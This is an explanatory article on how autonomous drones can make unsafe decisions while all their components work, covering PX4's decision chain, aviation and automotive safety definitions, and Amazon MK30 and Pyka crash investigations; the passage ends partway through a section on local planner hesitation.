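# Unsafe decisions by autonomous drones whose components work

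## How an autonomous drone decides, and what counts as an unsafe decision

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies without a pilot steering it. A person sets the task, and software on board works out where the aircraft is, chooses a path and controls the motors. Farmers, surveyors, rescue teams and delivery companies use them. A drone can crash because a part breaks, but it can also crash with every part working if the software miscalculates its position, picks a path through a tree or starts to land in the wrong place.

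An *unsafe decision* is a choice by the drone's software that creates a hazard while all hardware works to its specification. Separating such decisions from breakage matters because spare parts, duplicate sensors and regular maintenance protect a drone against wear but do much less against unsafe decisions. The same software would make the same decision again, even on a spare aircraft.

### One delivery flight through the decision chain

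Suppose a four-rotor drone has to carry a parcel from a depot to a garden two kilometres away. It runs PX4, one of the most popular open-source autopilots (software that flies the aircraft).

The chain begins with sensors. According to PX4's hardware overview, the flight controller, the small computer that runs the autopilot, often has a built-in compass, barometer and inertial measurement units, which sense acceleration and rotation. Most drivers for the inertial units take 1,000 samples a second and publish 250 readings a second, according to the PX4 architecture documentation. The delivery drone's other sensors are a satellite receiver and a forward-looking camera.

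An estimator then combines these measurements into a *state estimate*, the software's current figures for position, height, speed and attitude (how the aircraft tilts and which way it points). The later stages use only this estimate. If it is three metres too far east, the drone will fly three metres west of its intended line, and the software will not detect the deviation.

Next, the software needs information about obstacles in the drone's path. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) studied a PX4 set-up in which a separate module, PX4-Avoidance, gathers this information from cameras and distance sensors. Their drone, like many commercial ones, had a single front-facing stereo camera, so it had to turn to detect obstacles in other directions.

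In this set-up, the *planner*, the software that chooses the next waypoints, works in two steps. First, PX4 computes a desired waypoint (x_d, y_d, z_d, r_d), made up of three coordinates and a heading, that leads towards the next point of the mission. Khatiri and colleagues call this waypoint "blind" because it ignores obstacles. PX4-Avoidance then checks whether the waypoint would bring the drone too close to an obstacle and, if so, replaces it with a corrected waypoint (x_s, y_s, z_s, r_s). The cycle repeats as the drone moves. On the delivery flight, the straight line to the garden may run through a poplar, in which case the blind waypoint lies inside the tree and the corrected one beside it. The design's obvious weakness is that if the camera misses the poplar, the drone keeps following the blind waypoint.

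Flight-mode logic determines which rules apply. A *flight mode* is a named state of the autopilot, such as mission, hold, return or land. In mission mode, PX4 follows a stored plan of waypoints and instructions with minimal human intervention. A *failsafe*, an automatic response to a detected problem, may switch the drone from mission to return when the battery runs low. The drone then heads for a different destination under different rules, even though it is in the same place with the same poplar in front of it.

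Motor control comes last. A position controller compares the waypoint with the estimated position and calculates the tilt and thrust needed to close the gap. A mixer converts the resulting force commands into a command for each motor, within set limits. Neither step evaluates the route, so if the route leads into a tree, a better controller will only follow it more accurately.

The word "chain" is a slight simplification, because PX4's modules run in parallel, exchange messages over a shared bus, and update when new data arrives. The Navigator, the module for autonomous flight, runs considerably slower than the inertial sensors. PX4 still logs the desired and corrected waypoints, sensor outputs and motor signals, so an investigator can compare the stages. If the corrected waypoints lead through the tree, the problem lies in obstacle detection or avoidance. If they lead clear of the tree and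 the drone hit it anyway, the investigator would suspect the state estimate, the controller or the wind. However, the logged position is itself an estimate, so a flight with a false position can leave a log that looks normal.

A decision can be unsafe without ending in a crash. Khatiri and colleagues required their simulated drone to keep a safe distance from obstacles as well as avoid hitting them, in case of a gust, for example. Earlier work had suggested 1.5 metres for a drone of that size. In four test flights that differed only in the exact placement of one obstacle, the drone kept that distance twice and came closer twice, colliding once. The researchers still preferred to label flights by hand rather than apply a fixed threshold, which suggests that distance alone is a rough measure of danger.

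### Failures, errors and insufficiencies

Aviation regulators use "failure" more narrowly than everyday language does. *SAIL III Means of Compliance with OSO#05/10/12* (2023), proposed guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for medium-risk drone operations, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component, part or element can no longer function as intended. The definition includes loss of function and malfunction but excludes errors, which may cause failures. A *component failure* is a failure, in this sense, of a physical part such as a motor, battery or sensor.

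EASA's document has no separate entry for "error". Its entry on development assurance, however, refers to errors in requirements, design and implementation, so an error is a mistake that people made while they specified, designed or built the system. (Car engineers also use the word for a gap between a computed value and the true one, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, do when they discuss perception software. A position error of three metres is an error in their sense and may involve no mistake by anyone.)

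The distinction affects what a manufacturer must show. An applicant who chooses a quantitative approach should show that the combined probability of all failure conditions leading to loss of control is less than 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, or one in 2,000 hours. This figure assumes that technical causes account for half of all losses of control. For software, EASA asks for a disciplined development process. If a coding error could lead directly to loss of control, the developer should follow a recognised standard at a set level of rigour. This requirement does not apply if another item on board can prevent the loss, which is one advantage of runtime assurance, where a monitor can switch control to a trusted backup. EASA excludes artificial intelligence from the document and states that AI will need its own demonstration of compliance.

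Some dangerous situations do not fit either word well. For example, a camera may meet its data sheet in full and still be unable to resolve a thin power cable at dusk, even though nothing has failed. Leaving cables out of the requirements could be called an error, but the designers may have had no reason to expect a cable there, and better requirements would not have increased the camera's resolution.

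Car makers have terms for this. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise from *functional insufficiencies*. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, gives the standard's scope as series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so its terms apply to drones only by analogy. The analogy is limited because a car that runs out of safe options can usually brake to a standstill, while a drone that stops in mid-air keeps draining its battery.

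*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists the standard's definitions. A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification, where the requirements are incomplete, or a performance insufficiency, where a limit of technical capability contributes to hazardous behaviour. Either kind leads to hazardous behaviour only when a specific circumstance, called a *triggering condition*, activates it.

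*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) illustrates an insufficiency and its triggering condition with a car whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. On a straight road the car works as intended. On a curve with a slower vehicle ahead, the radar detects that vehicle late, so the car brakes late and hits it from behind. The narrow field of view is the insufficiency, and the slower vehicle on the curve is the triggering condition. For the delivery drone, the insufficiency is the camera's limited resolution, and the triggering condition is the cable at dusk.

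Triggering conditions usually combine several things. When a detector misses an object, Czarnecki and Kuwajima include both the object and whatever helped to hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. They also point out that a single missed detection is typically harmless, because later braking can make up for it, whereas a persistent miss may leave no time to recover. The same is true for a drone flying at ten metres a second, which hardly moves if it loses sight of the poplar for one camera frame but covers twenty metres if it loses sight of it for two seconds.

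### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Much of the engineering case for treating these situations separately comes from Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Traditional safety analysis divides a system into components, estimates how often each one fails and combines the results. Stoll (2020) notes in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* that this works only if the design presents no hazard when every component works as it should. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that software-heavy systems often break that assumption. They also object on mathematical grounds that a failure probability presupposes random events, and software does not fail at random.

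A bursting tank is an example of the older kind of accident. Moisture corrodes the metal, which weakens until pressure tears it open. Thicker walls or a protective barrier would interrupt this sequence.

The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected using sensitive sensors on the legs. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals from those sensors. Engineers knew this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Programmers had also set the touchdown routine to start early to spread the load on the processor. The routine read the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, and the spacecraft was lost. Leveson and Thomas point out that no component failed, since the sensors produced noise that engineers expected and the software met its requirements. A second set of identical sensors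 would have produced the same noise.

Protective logic can also cause accidents of this type. Aircraft software blocks the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the runway, until signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed indicate a landing. In one case Leveson and Thomas describe, the wheels slid on a very wet runway, the signs did not appear, and the software kept the reversers locked while the aircraft ran off the end. A drone's failsafes are also protective logic and depend on similar signs.

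Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst environment, whatever caused that state. EASA's definition is narrower because it ties a hazard to a condition that failures or errors cause or contribute to. Next, the analyst draws the system as control loops, with commands going down and feedback coming up, and examines how each command could be unsafe. Finally, the analyst works out why the software or the pilot might issue an unsafe command, or why a correct command might not take effect.

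STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The examples apply them to the delivery flight.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | A tree stands on the route and no corrected waypoint arrives |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The flight-mode logic orders a landing above a busy road |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The corrected waypoint arrives when the drone can no longer turn in time |
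| Held too long or stopped too soon | The climb over a house ends just below the ridge of the roof |

Whether a command in the table is unsafe depends on the context. Landing, for example, is the right decision above the garden. Leveson and Thomas insist on stating the context because engineers would never have included a command that was always unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. But they developed and teach the method, and the evidence they refer readers to is workshop presentations, so the claim deserves some caution. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, which is a problem for anyone who must meet a probability target per flight hour.

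*Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations* (Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou, 2017) starts from three hazards: unsafe separation from the ground or objects on it, unsafe separation from other powered aircraft, and uncontrolled flight over a congested area. It derives 70 safety requirements and compares them with 19 popular models, which met them to a low or moderate extent. Those models are now old. More importantly here, the analysis covers the interaction between user and drone but not the drone's software, so it cannot show which stage of the decision chain needs the most attention.

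### A working test

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the drone would do the same thing again with identical new parts, the same software and data, and the same circumstances. If it would not, a part had probably failed. Otherwise, the cause lies in the design, the code or the data.

Simulated parts do not wear out, so a simulator comes close to running this test on demand. But Khatiri and colleagues found that repeated runs of one scenario could differ considerably, and that borderline scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others. They attribute this to randomness in the sensors, the algorithms and the simulator itself. "The same thing" should therefore mean that the behaviour returns at a similar rate. A single clean repeat proves little, because a fault that appears in one run out of ten has about a 35% chance of not appearing even in ten repeats (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

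**A broken propeller** is a component failure, because a new propeller restores normal flight. If the designers chose a propeller too weak for the load, each replacement will also break. The failure is then still real but results from a design error, as EASA's wording allows. The drone might also survive the break, only for its failsafe to send it home across a town when it could have landed in a field. Strictly speaking, this is not an unsafe decision, since the hardware no longer works to specification. One can still test the failsafe by keeping the propeller broken and replacing everything else.

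A lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Suppose that raindrops scatter the pulses and produce phantom obstacles. A new lidar of the same model will do the same in the same rain, so this is a functional insufficiency with rain as the triggering condition. If water has entered through a worn seal, a new unit solves the problem, and the old one had failed. The classification is less clear if the data sheet specifies good performance in rain that no unit of that model delivers. Replacing the unit would not help, which points to the design, yet the hardware does not meet its specification. Taking off in the rain may itself have been the unsafe decision if, as Koopman and Widen argue, an autonomous vehicle must keep itself within the conditions its makers designed it for, including by refusing to start.

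Suppose a programmer reversed a sign, and the drone turns towards obstacles on its left. A fresh copy of the program would behave the same way, so this is an unsafe decision. The mistake is not necessarily a functional insufficiency, however. ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, and Koopman and Widen count software defects among the causes of failure under that standard. Conrad and Schildbach make the same distinction. Their planner relies on an optimisation program that reports whether it has found a usable path. They analyse what happens when the program cannot find one in time, but they class a false report of success as a software fault and set it aside. Unsafe decisions are therefore a wider category than functional insufficiencies, because they include the results of ordinary bugs. Bugs that depend on timing are harder to classify,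 since modules running in parallel may exchange messages in a slightly different order on the next flight.

**An obstacle missing from the map.** A builder puts up a crane beside the garden, and the drone's stored map does not show it. Swapping the map for an identical copy would not change the drone's path, because the copy omits the crane too. If the designers assumed that maps would always be complete, their specification was insufficient, and the crane is the triggering condition. Such assumptions are common and sometimes explicit. Conrad and Schildbach, for example, state that their planner may treat all map data as fully accurate, so whoever installs it must make sure that the data is accurate. If a corrected map was available but the operator had not loaded it, the result of the swap depends on whether an "identical new" map means a copy of the old file or the current edition. The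 planner did what its designers intended with the map it had, and EASA's safety assessment would exclude the operator's lapse as an error in operational procedures.

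## Acting correctly on a false picture of the world

A drone normally stops its motors once it has landed, because a spinning propeller can injure anyone who walks up to it. The software applies this rule to an estimated height ĥ = h + e, where h is the true height and e is the error. Suppose the rule stops the motors when ĥ drops below 0.2 metres. If the drone is 60 metres up and e is −60 metres, then ĥ is 0, and the software follows the rule correctly by stopping the motors in mid-air.

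Similarly, a planner whose rule is to stay five metres from every obstacle on its list protects the drone only if the list is complete and accurate. An obstacle may be missing, like the unseen poplar or the unmapped crane on the delivery flight, or listed at the wrong height. Engineers who review only the rule will not find either error. A wider margin compensates for small errors, such as a tree recorded a metre too short, but not for a missing tree.

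### Motors off at 217 feet

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Both were MK30s, which have six propellers, take off vertically and then cruise like an aeroplane. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg report that appeared in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut the power to all six propellers. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Ignoring air resistance, a drone falling from 66 metres hits the ground in less than four seconds, at about 130 kilometres an hour. Even if the software had detected the mistake, it would have had hardly any time to restart the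 motors.

Bloomberg reviewed documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States. According to the documents, faulty readings from the lidar that measured height led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a web page that reproduces the NTSB's entry for one of the two aircraft, gives the agency's probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that resulted in a loss of engine power. According to Bloomberg, the software shut off the motors, so the loss of power did not come from a motor fault.

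Amazon says it designs trials at Pendleton to push the aircraft to their limits. In February 2025, for example, staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). The December flights were practice deliveries with new software, and no published account of them mentions a staged hazard of that kind.

The two crashes come close to a natural version of the replacement test in the previous section. A second aircraft, with its own lidar and motors but the same update, made the same decision four minutes after the first. Two worn sensors could fail in the same way on the same morning, but the shared software is a much more likely explanation. Bloomberg writes that the sensors "failed", but if the lidars returned the signals that their makers specified and the new software misread them, no component failed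 in the sense used here. The published findings do not include the lidar's specification, so they do not show whether this was the case.

Sources disagree on whether it was raining. Bloomberg reports that the drones were flying through light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made rain more likely to confuse the sensors. FLYING's November 2025 magazine article *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* cites the NTSB's final report as stating that there was no rain in the area that day. FLYING had earlier repeated the light-rain explanation in its coverage of Amazon's service pause in January 2025. RecallCheck's copy of the entry lists the weather only as "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), which means that visibility and cloud were good enough to fly by sight and does not rule out light rain.

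A final report normally deserves more weight than the documents an agency gathers while preparing it, but both accounts could be partly right. The update may have made the lidar more sensitive to rain even if something else set it off that morning, or a shower may have crossed the range without reaching the nearest weather station. The probable cause stands either way, since it cites the update and not the weather. The triggering condition remains unknown, and engineers need to know it to reproduce the fault and confirm that they have removed it.

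If it did rain, the drones were within the conditions Amazon had advertised. In the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*, the caption of a photo from a 2023 company event describes the MK30 as able to fly in light rain.

After Amazon's MK30 drone began delivering near Phoenix in November 2024, the company found that dust could sometimes interfere with the readings of an altitude sensor. Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025. On 12 March, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved updates that included changes to altitude sensing, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon said that the December crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause.

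### When a second sensor helps

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, also detected landings with two squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that the ground pushed in when the drone touched down. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. The MK30 has no squat switches. Three people familiar with the situation said that this kind of backup might have prevented the crashes.

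It is unclear why Amazon removed the switches. Bloomberg suggests that engineers may have wanted to reduce cost and weight. One of its sources pointed to a change in how the drones deliver packages. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, but the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres) and needs to land only at its base.

Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessor, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, the company gave the New York Post a similar reply.

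A little arithmetic helps in judging this argument. Suppose that each of three sensors wrongly signals a landing on one approach in 1,000, so p = 0.001. A drone that relies on one sensor will cut its motors in mid-air once in 1,000 approaches. With a two-out-of-three vote, at least two sensors must be wrong at the same time. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely, the probability is

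3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about three in a million. The vote makes the drone more than 300 times safer in this respect.

Now suppose that one error in ten comes from a *common cause*, a circumstance that misleads all three sensors together. That cause alone defeats the vote once in 10,000 approaches, which is over 30 times as often as before. Adding a fourth and a fifth sensor with the same weakness would leave the figure where it is. (The numbers are invented, and real error rates for these sensors are not public.)

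Three identical lidars running the Pendleton update would have been a poor safeguard, since whatever caused a false reading in one would probably have affected the others. A squat switch detects landing when the ground pushes in a metal prong, and neither rain nor a change to the lidar's software can push in that prong 66 metres above the ground. Both switches should therefore have indicated that the drone was still flying and outvoted the lidar two to one. Bloomberg's sources have the stronger argument about this particular fault, provided their description of the MK27 is accurate.

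Kudrna's objection still has some force, because the switches could have caused other accidents. Both prongs have the same design, so mud or a hard jolt might push them in together, and they would then outvote a correct lidar reading. Contact sensors can give false signals in flight, as the sensors in the Mars Polar Lander's legs did. The switches could also miss a real landing. A drone that lands on soft ground may not press them at all, and its motors will keep running next to whoever comes to collect it. Making one of these errors rarer often makes the other more common.

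Amazon says the updated MK30 uses several sensor inputs so that a false lidar reading can no longer cause an accident. Kudrna declined to describe how this works, so outsiders cannot judge whether the inputs are independent. A barometer would be a reasonable check on a lidar because it senses air pressure, which raindrops and dust in the beam do not affect. Its readings drift by some metres as the weather changes, which is too much for a gentle touchdown but far too little to make 66 metres read as zero. A downward-facing camera is a less obvious choice, since thick dust can also spoil its view. An accelerometer alone is of little use because it reads the same in a steady descent as on the ground.

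Even if sensors work on different physical principles, a bug in a program that combines all their readings affects all of that program's output. Computers that check each other can also share an error if they rely on the same data. Amazon describes a separate monitoring computer on the MK30 that tracks the main flight control algorithm and can pass control to a backup controller if it detects an anomaly. If such a computer used the same false height reading as the main one, a command to cut the motors at 66 metres would look like the normal end of a landing. A rule against stopping the motors high above the ground would have blocked the command only if the rule used a height from a different source.

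### A crane raised after the morning scan

On 1 October 2025, two more MK30s crashed within ten minutes of each other after hitting the same construction crane, this time during commercial deliveries in Tolleson, Arizona. The times in the NTSB's records for both aircraft, reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), show how the drones' information went out of date.

| Local time | Event |
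|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles (2 kilometres) from Amazon's delivery centre |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews carry out their morning rooftop scan and identify no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | The crane's crew raises it |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone climbs and leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data ends about 150 feet west of the crane |
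| 09:56:25 | The second drone climbs and leaves |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends about 160 feet east of the crane |

When ground crews scanned the area at 06:58, the crane was already on the site, but its crew had not yet raised it. Amazon's procedure called for two scans a day, one in the morning and one at about midday, roughly five hours apart. An obstacle that appears at a random moment between those scans goes unrecorded for two and a half hours on average. This crane had been up for about two hours when the first drone struck it. The rule of flying the planned route at about 200 feet was reasonable for the landscape that the ground crews had scanned.

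The second crash is harder to excuse because the first drone's data had been missing for more than seven minutes when the second drone left. The crane operator had felt the first impact, stopped work and was looking into the strike when the second drone hit. The NTSB does not say what Amazon's staff knew at that point or whether any procedure required them to hold further departures. FLYING reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents pilots of crewed aircraft, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. The association was lobbying over proposed drone rules at the time, but its inference is sound up to a point, since both flights relied on the same scan and the second was no more likely to avoid the crane than the first.

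The reported heights conflict. According to NTSB Reports, the first drone's last recorded height was about 200 feet above the ground, as planned. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197.3 feet and that the drones struck it between 150 and 165 feet. A drone at 200 feet would have passed just above the tip or clipped it. The operator may have misjudged the point of impact from below, or the drone may have been 35 to 50 feet lower than its data indicated. In the second case, the drone would also have had a wrong state estimate, in addition to an outdated map. No published evidence favors the second explanation, but flight data cannot rule it out because the recorded height is itself an estimate.

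The second drone's data shows a sharp descent from about 200 feet to about 60 feet in the last four seconds. According to FLYING, it is unclear whether this came before or after the impact. The drone was heading east and contact with it ended east of the crane, so at least part of the descent probably followed the collision.

A bigger gap concerns the drones' own sensors. Amazon says that the MK30's perception system can identify obstacles, and the FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) mentions "detect and avoid" technology. Yet two drones flew into a crane nearly 200 feet tall in daylight, with ten miles of visibility and no wind. The NTSB's text does not cover whether the cameras picked up the crane, whether the software recognised it as an obstacle, or whether either drone tried to turn. The system may not have been checking for cranes at that stage of flight.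 Amazon describes the cameras as being used en route to avoid other aircraft, which is what "detect and avoid" usually means in aviation. A detector tuned to moving aircraft could easily treat a stationary lattice boom as background. This is a guess, and a late detection or a planner that did not act on the detection would fit the published facts equally well.

Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reports that Amazon completed an internal review within a day and said it was confident that there had been no issue with the drones or the technology that supports them. Amazon nevertheless added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. Its statement may well be true if it means that nothing malfunctioned, but it does not show that the design was sufficient. A drone that depends on a twice-daily scan to avoid cranes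 has a functional insufficiency whenever a builder raises one between scans. More inspections shorten the time that a new crane can go undetected but do not eliminate it.

The NTSB had not published a probable cause for either Tolleson aircraft by late August 2026. Its entries were still factual reports.

### Tree heights measured from the wrong ground

An accident in March 2026 has a clear probable cause. Pyka, an American maker of electric aircraft, was testing its Pelican Cargo, an uncrewed aeroplane with four motors, at Summit Point in West Virginia. As the aircraft was landing autonomously, its wing hit a tree about 60 feet above the ground. The aircraft then struck a power line and broke apart on the ground. Nobody was hurt.

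Before the flight, Pyka's staff measured the nearby trees as about 46 feet (14 metres) tall and entered that height into the mission planning software. They had measured from the level of the runway, but the trees stood on lower ground, and the software treated that height as measured from the base of each tree. Its map therefore placed the treetops too low by the difference in ground level. After the accident, the company also found a tree about 15 feet taller than its neighbours that nobody had entered into the software.

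NTSB Reports, which reproduces the investigation, does not give d. The wing struck about 14 feet above where the software placed the treetops, so either a dip of that size in the ground or the taller tree could explain the collision by itself. The NTSB named the inaccurate obstacle height as the probable cause.

The flight had more human supervision than most, with a pilot in command, a remote pilot, a ground station operator and two visual observers. One observer stood level with what the team believed was the tallest obstacle on the approach. The aircraft made several passes to check its clearance before the pilot decided to let it land. These checks were less independent than they appear, because the choice of where to post that observer relied on the same survey as the software. The passes provided separate evidence of clearance, but only for the path and height at which the aircraft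 flew them.

The Pelican had no lidar or comparable sensor for detecting obstacles. The NTSB notes that such a sensor could have detected the tree and aborted the landing. This crash is a stronger case for adding a sensor than the Pendleton crashes are, because a lidar's errors don't depend on whether a surveyor measured from the runway or from the foot of the tree. Lidar also needs no list of trees, and it can detect a tree with a dense crown fairly easily, unlike a cable.

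### Cables above back gardens

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas, where the company had started commercial service earlier that month. The drone then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", an automatic landing at a spot its sensors identify as clear. The propellers were damaged, nobody was hurt, and Amazon paid to repair the cable. Amazon reported the event, and the FAA opened an inquiry that was still under way when FLYING covered it that month. The NTSB classed the strike as a "non-action event", below its threshold for an inquiry, and did not investigate.

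A year later, a similar strike caused a crash. On 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, then hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. The customer, Jim Brennan, quoted in Mint, saw that the drone was under the wire and about to rise into it. The impact knocked off a propeller, and the aircraft, which weighs nearly 80 pounds (36 kilograms) empty, wobbled out of control onto a neighbour's garage. According to the FAA's preliminary report, it also became entangled in power lines. Three days later, the FAA said it would investigate, while the NTSB was gathering information and had not decided whether to open a formal investigation, as Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* also reports.

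Neither regulator has published a finding on why the software did not avoid the cables. Poor light cannot be the whole explanation. The Huntington Woods crash happened at about 4:30 p.m., close to sunset in late November, but the Waco strike happened at about 12:45 p.m.

Thin cables are difficult for cameras for geometric reasons. The width of an object in an image, in pixels, is roughly n = f·w/d, where w is its real width, d its distance and f the focal length expressed in pixels. A camera with a 90-degree view and 1,280 pixels across has f = 640. A cable one centimetre thick, 20 metres away, is then about a third of a pixel wide. Each pixel along it mixes a little cable with a lot of sky or foliage, and the difference in brightness may be smaller than the noise in the image. At five metres the cable is a little over one pixel wide, but by then the drone has little room to stop. (The MK30's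 cameras may well be sharper than this, which would increase these distances without changing the relation.)

Stereo cameras can also miss a cable because they measure distance by finding the same point in two images and comparing where it appears. One stretch of bare cable looks much like the next, so if the cable runs parallel to the line between the two cameras, the software cannot tell which stretch matches which. Many methods also compare small patches of the image instead of single pixels. A patch that contains a sliver of cable and a large piece of lawn tends to get the lawn's distance, and the cable disappears from the depth map. The second camera is not an independent backup, because the same thin object causes both to fail.

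A lidar measures distance directly, but only where it sends a pulse. With pulses 0.2 degrees apart, the gaps at 20 metres are about seven centimetres, and a one-centimetre cable that runs parallel to the rows of pulses can lie between them. When a pulse does hit the cable, its spot may be several centimetres across, so most of the light continues past and only a faint echo comes back. Raindrops and dust also return faint, scattered echoes. Software that discards faint echoes to avoid phantom obstacles may discard the cable's too, but keeping them will sometimes make the drone brake or swerve for rain. Combining echoes over several scans can help, since a cable forms a line that stays in place and rain does not, but a drone in a small garden may not have time for this.

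Amazon's *A drone program taking flight* calls wire detection one of the hardest challenges for low-altitude flight, and claims that the company's drones can recognise and avoid wires on the way down into a garden and on the way up. The two wire strikes both happened on the way up, but they do not disprove that the drones can generally avoid wires.

The climb may be harder than the descent. After dropping the package from about 13 feet, the MK30 climbs vertically. Each drone had come down without hitting the cable, so either it climbed along a slightly different line or the cable had moved. A drift of a metre in the wind, or a similar change in the position estimate, could be enough to put a drone under a cable that it had passed safely a minute earlier. A downward-looking camera covers the area the drone is about to enter as it descends, but for the climb the software needs either an upward-looking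 sensor or a reliable memory of what the drone passed. Amazon has not explained which of these the MK30 relies on, so this account of the two strikes is only plausible.

Maps offer limited help. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link coordinates drone traffic for Amazon and others, told the Detroit television station WXYZ that some locations will not be mapped well enough. He suggested "more detection on the aircraft itself". A cable between a pole and a house is a small thing to survey, and an internet provider can add one on any working day. Like the Tolleson crane, it can appear after an area has been mapped, but it is much harder to spot from a rooftop.

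Amazon says that such incidents are extremely rare and that its drones make nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. The known cable strikes are few compared with the hundreds of thousands of packages it reports for 2026. But at 6,000 deliveries a day, even one strike per million deliveries would mean about two a year.

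## Choosing an unsafe path around obstacles and other drones

A planner can choose an unsafe path even when its information about nearby obstacles is correct. It has to balance a shorter route against more distance from obstacles, usually without information about what is just outside the camera's view. Other drones complicate the choice because they react to the same situation at the same time.

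### How a local planner scores directions

A *local planner* chooses the next few metres of flight from what the sensors currently detect. PX4-Avoidance, the module that corrected the waypoints on the delivery flight, includes one. PX4's page for the module also describes a global planner, which builds a map and searches it for a route. The global planner needs more computing power than the local planner, as well as an accurate position and heading. The local planner does not find the best route because it keeps no record of the areas the drone has already explored.

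The local planner is the most developed and most used part of the module. According to a reply in the forum thread *Algorithm behind PX4 avoidance library*, its algorithm, 3DVFH*, combines two earlier methods with custom changes for real-world use. It divides the space around the drone into cells by direction, as lines of latitude and longitude divide a globe, and uses distance readings to mark some cells as blocked. The planner scores each open direction, works out where a short step that way would take the drone, and repeats the calculation from there. This produces a tree of possible paths, and the drone heads for the first point on the best-scoring branch.

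Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, report that the planner recalculates the path every 100 milliseconds. (They also give the rate as 100 hertz, which would mean every 10 milliseconds, but PX4's figure of 10 to 20 sets of distance readings a second fits the slower rate.)

A simplified cost for a direction θ looks like this:

J(θ) = |θ − θ_goal| + w·C(θ) + 0.5·|θ − θ_now|

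The first term measures progress as the angle between the path's direction and the direction to the goal. C(θ) measures clearance and grows as the path comes closer to an obstacle, and the weight w sets how much clearance counts. The last term penalises sharp turns away from the current heading. The real function has further terms, such as a cost for climbing.

Suppose that the drone is heading straight for the garden and the poplar blocks the direct line. The planner compares two ways round it. (The numbers are invented.)

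| Direction | Progress | C(θ) | Smoothness | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° left, one metre from the tree | 15 | 30 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 82.5 |
| 40° right, well clear | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

The drone passes one metre from the tree when w = 1 and takes the wide route when w = 2. The choice changes at w = 1.25, and a designer who tuned the weight in open country might never notice whether it was above or below that value. The drone can choose the close path because a sum lets good progress make up for poor clearance. A fixed minimum distance prevents this by removing the close path before the planner scores anything, but in a cluttered place it may remove every path and leave the drone hovering.

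PX4 no longer maintains this code. The project's page opens with a warning that says so and asks the community for help. Ecosyste.ms' *PX4-Avoidance*, an index entry for the project, listed it as archived in May 2025, with the last change dated 10 April 2024. Researchers have kept testing it since then, so it remains the best-documented example of an open-source local planner. However, a company that has built it into a product has to fix any faults itself.

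### Hesitation and narrow gaps

A wall directly across the route can give two directions equal scores. Suppose its left and right edges are both 30 degrees from the goal, with the same clearance. Each direction gets a penalty of 30 for progress and 15 for smoothness. A little noise in the distance readings makes the left edge look slightly better, and the drone starts to turn left.

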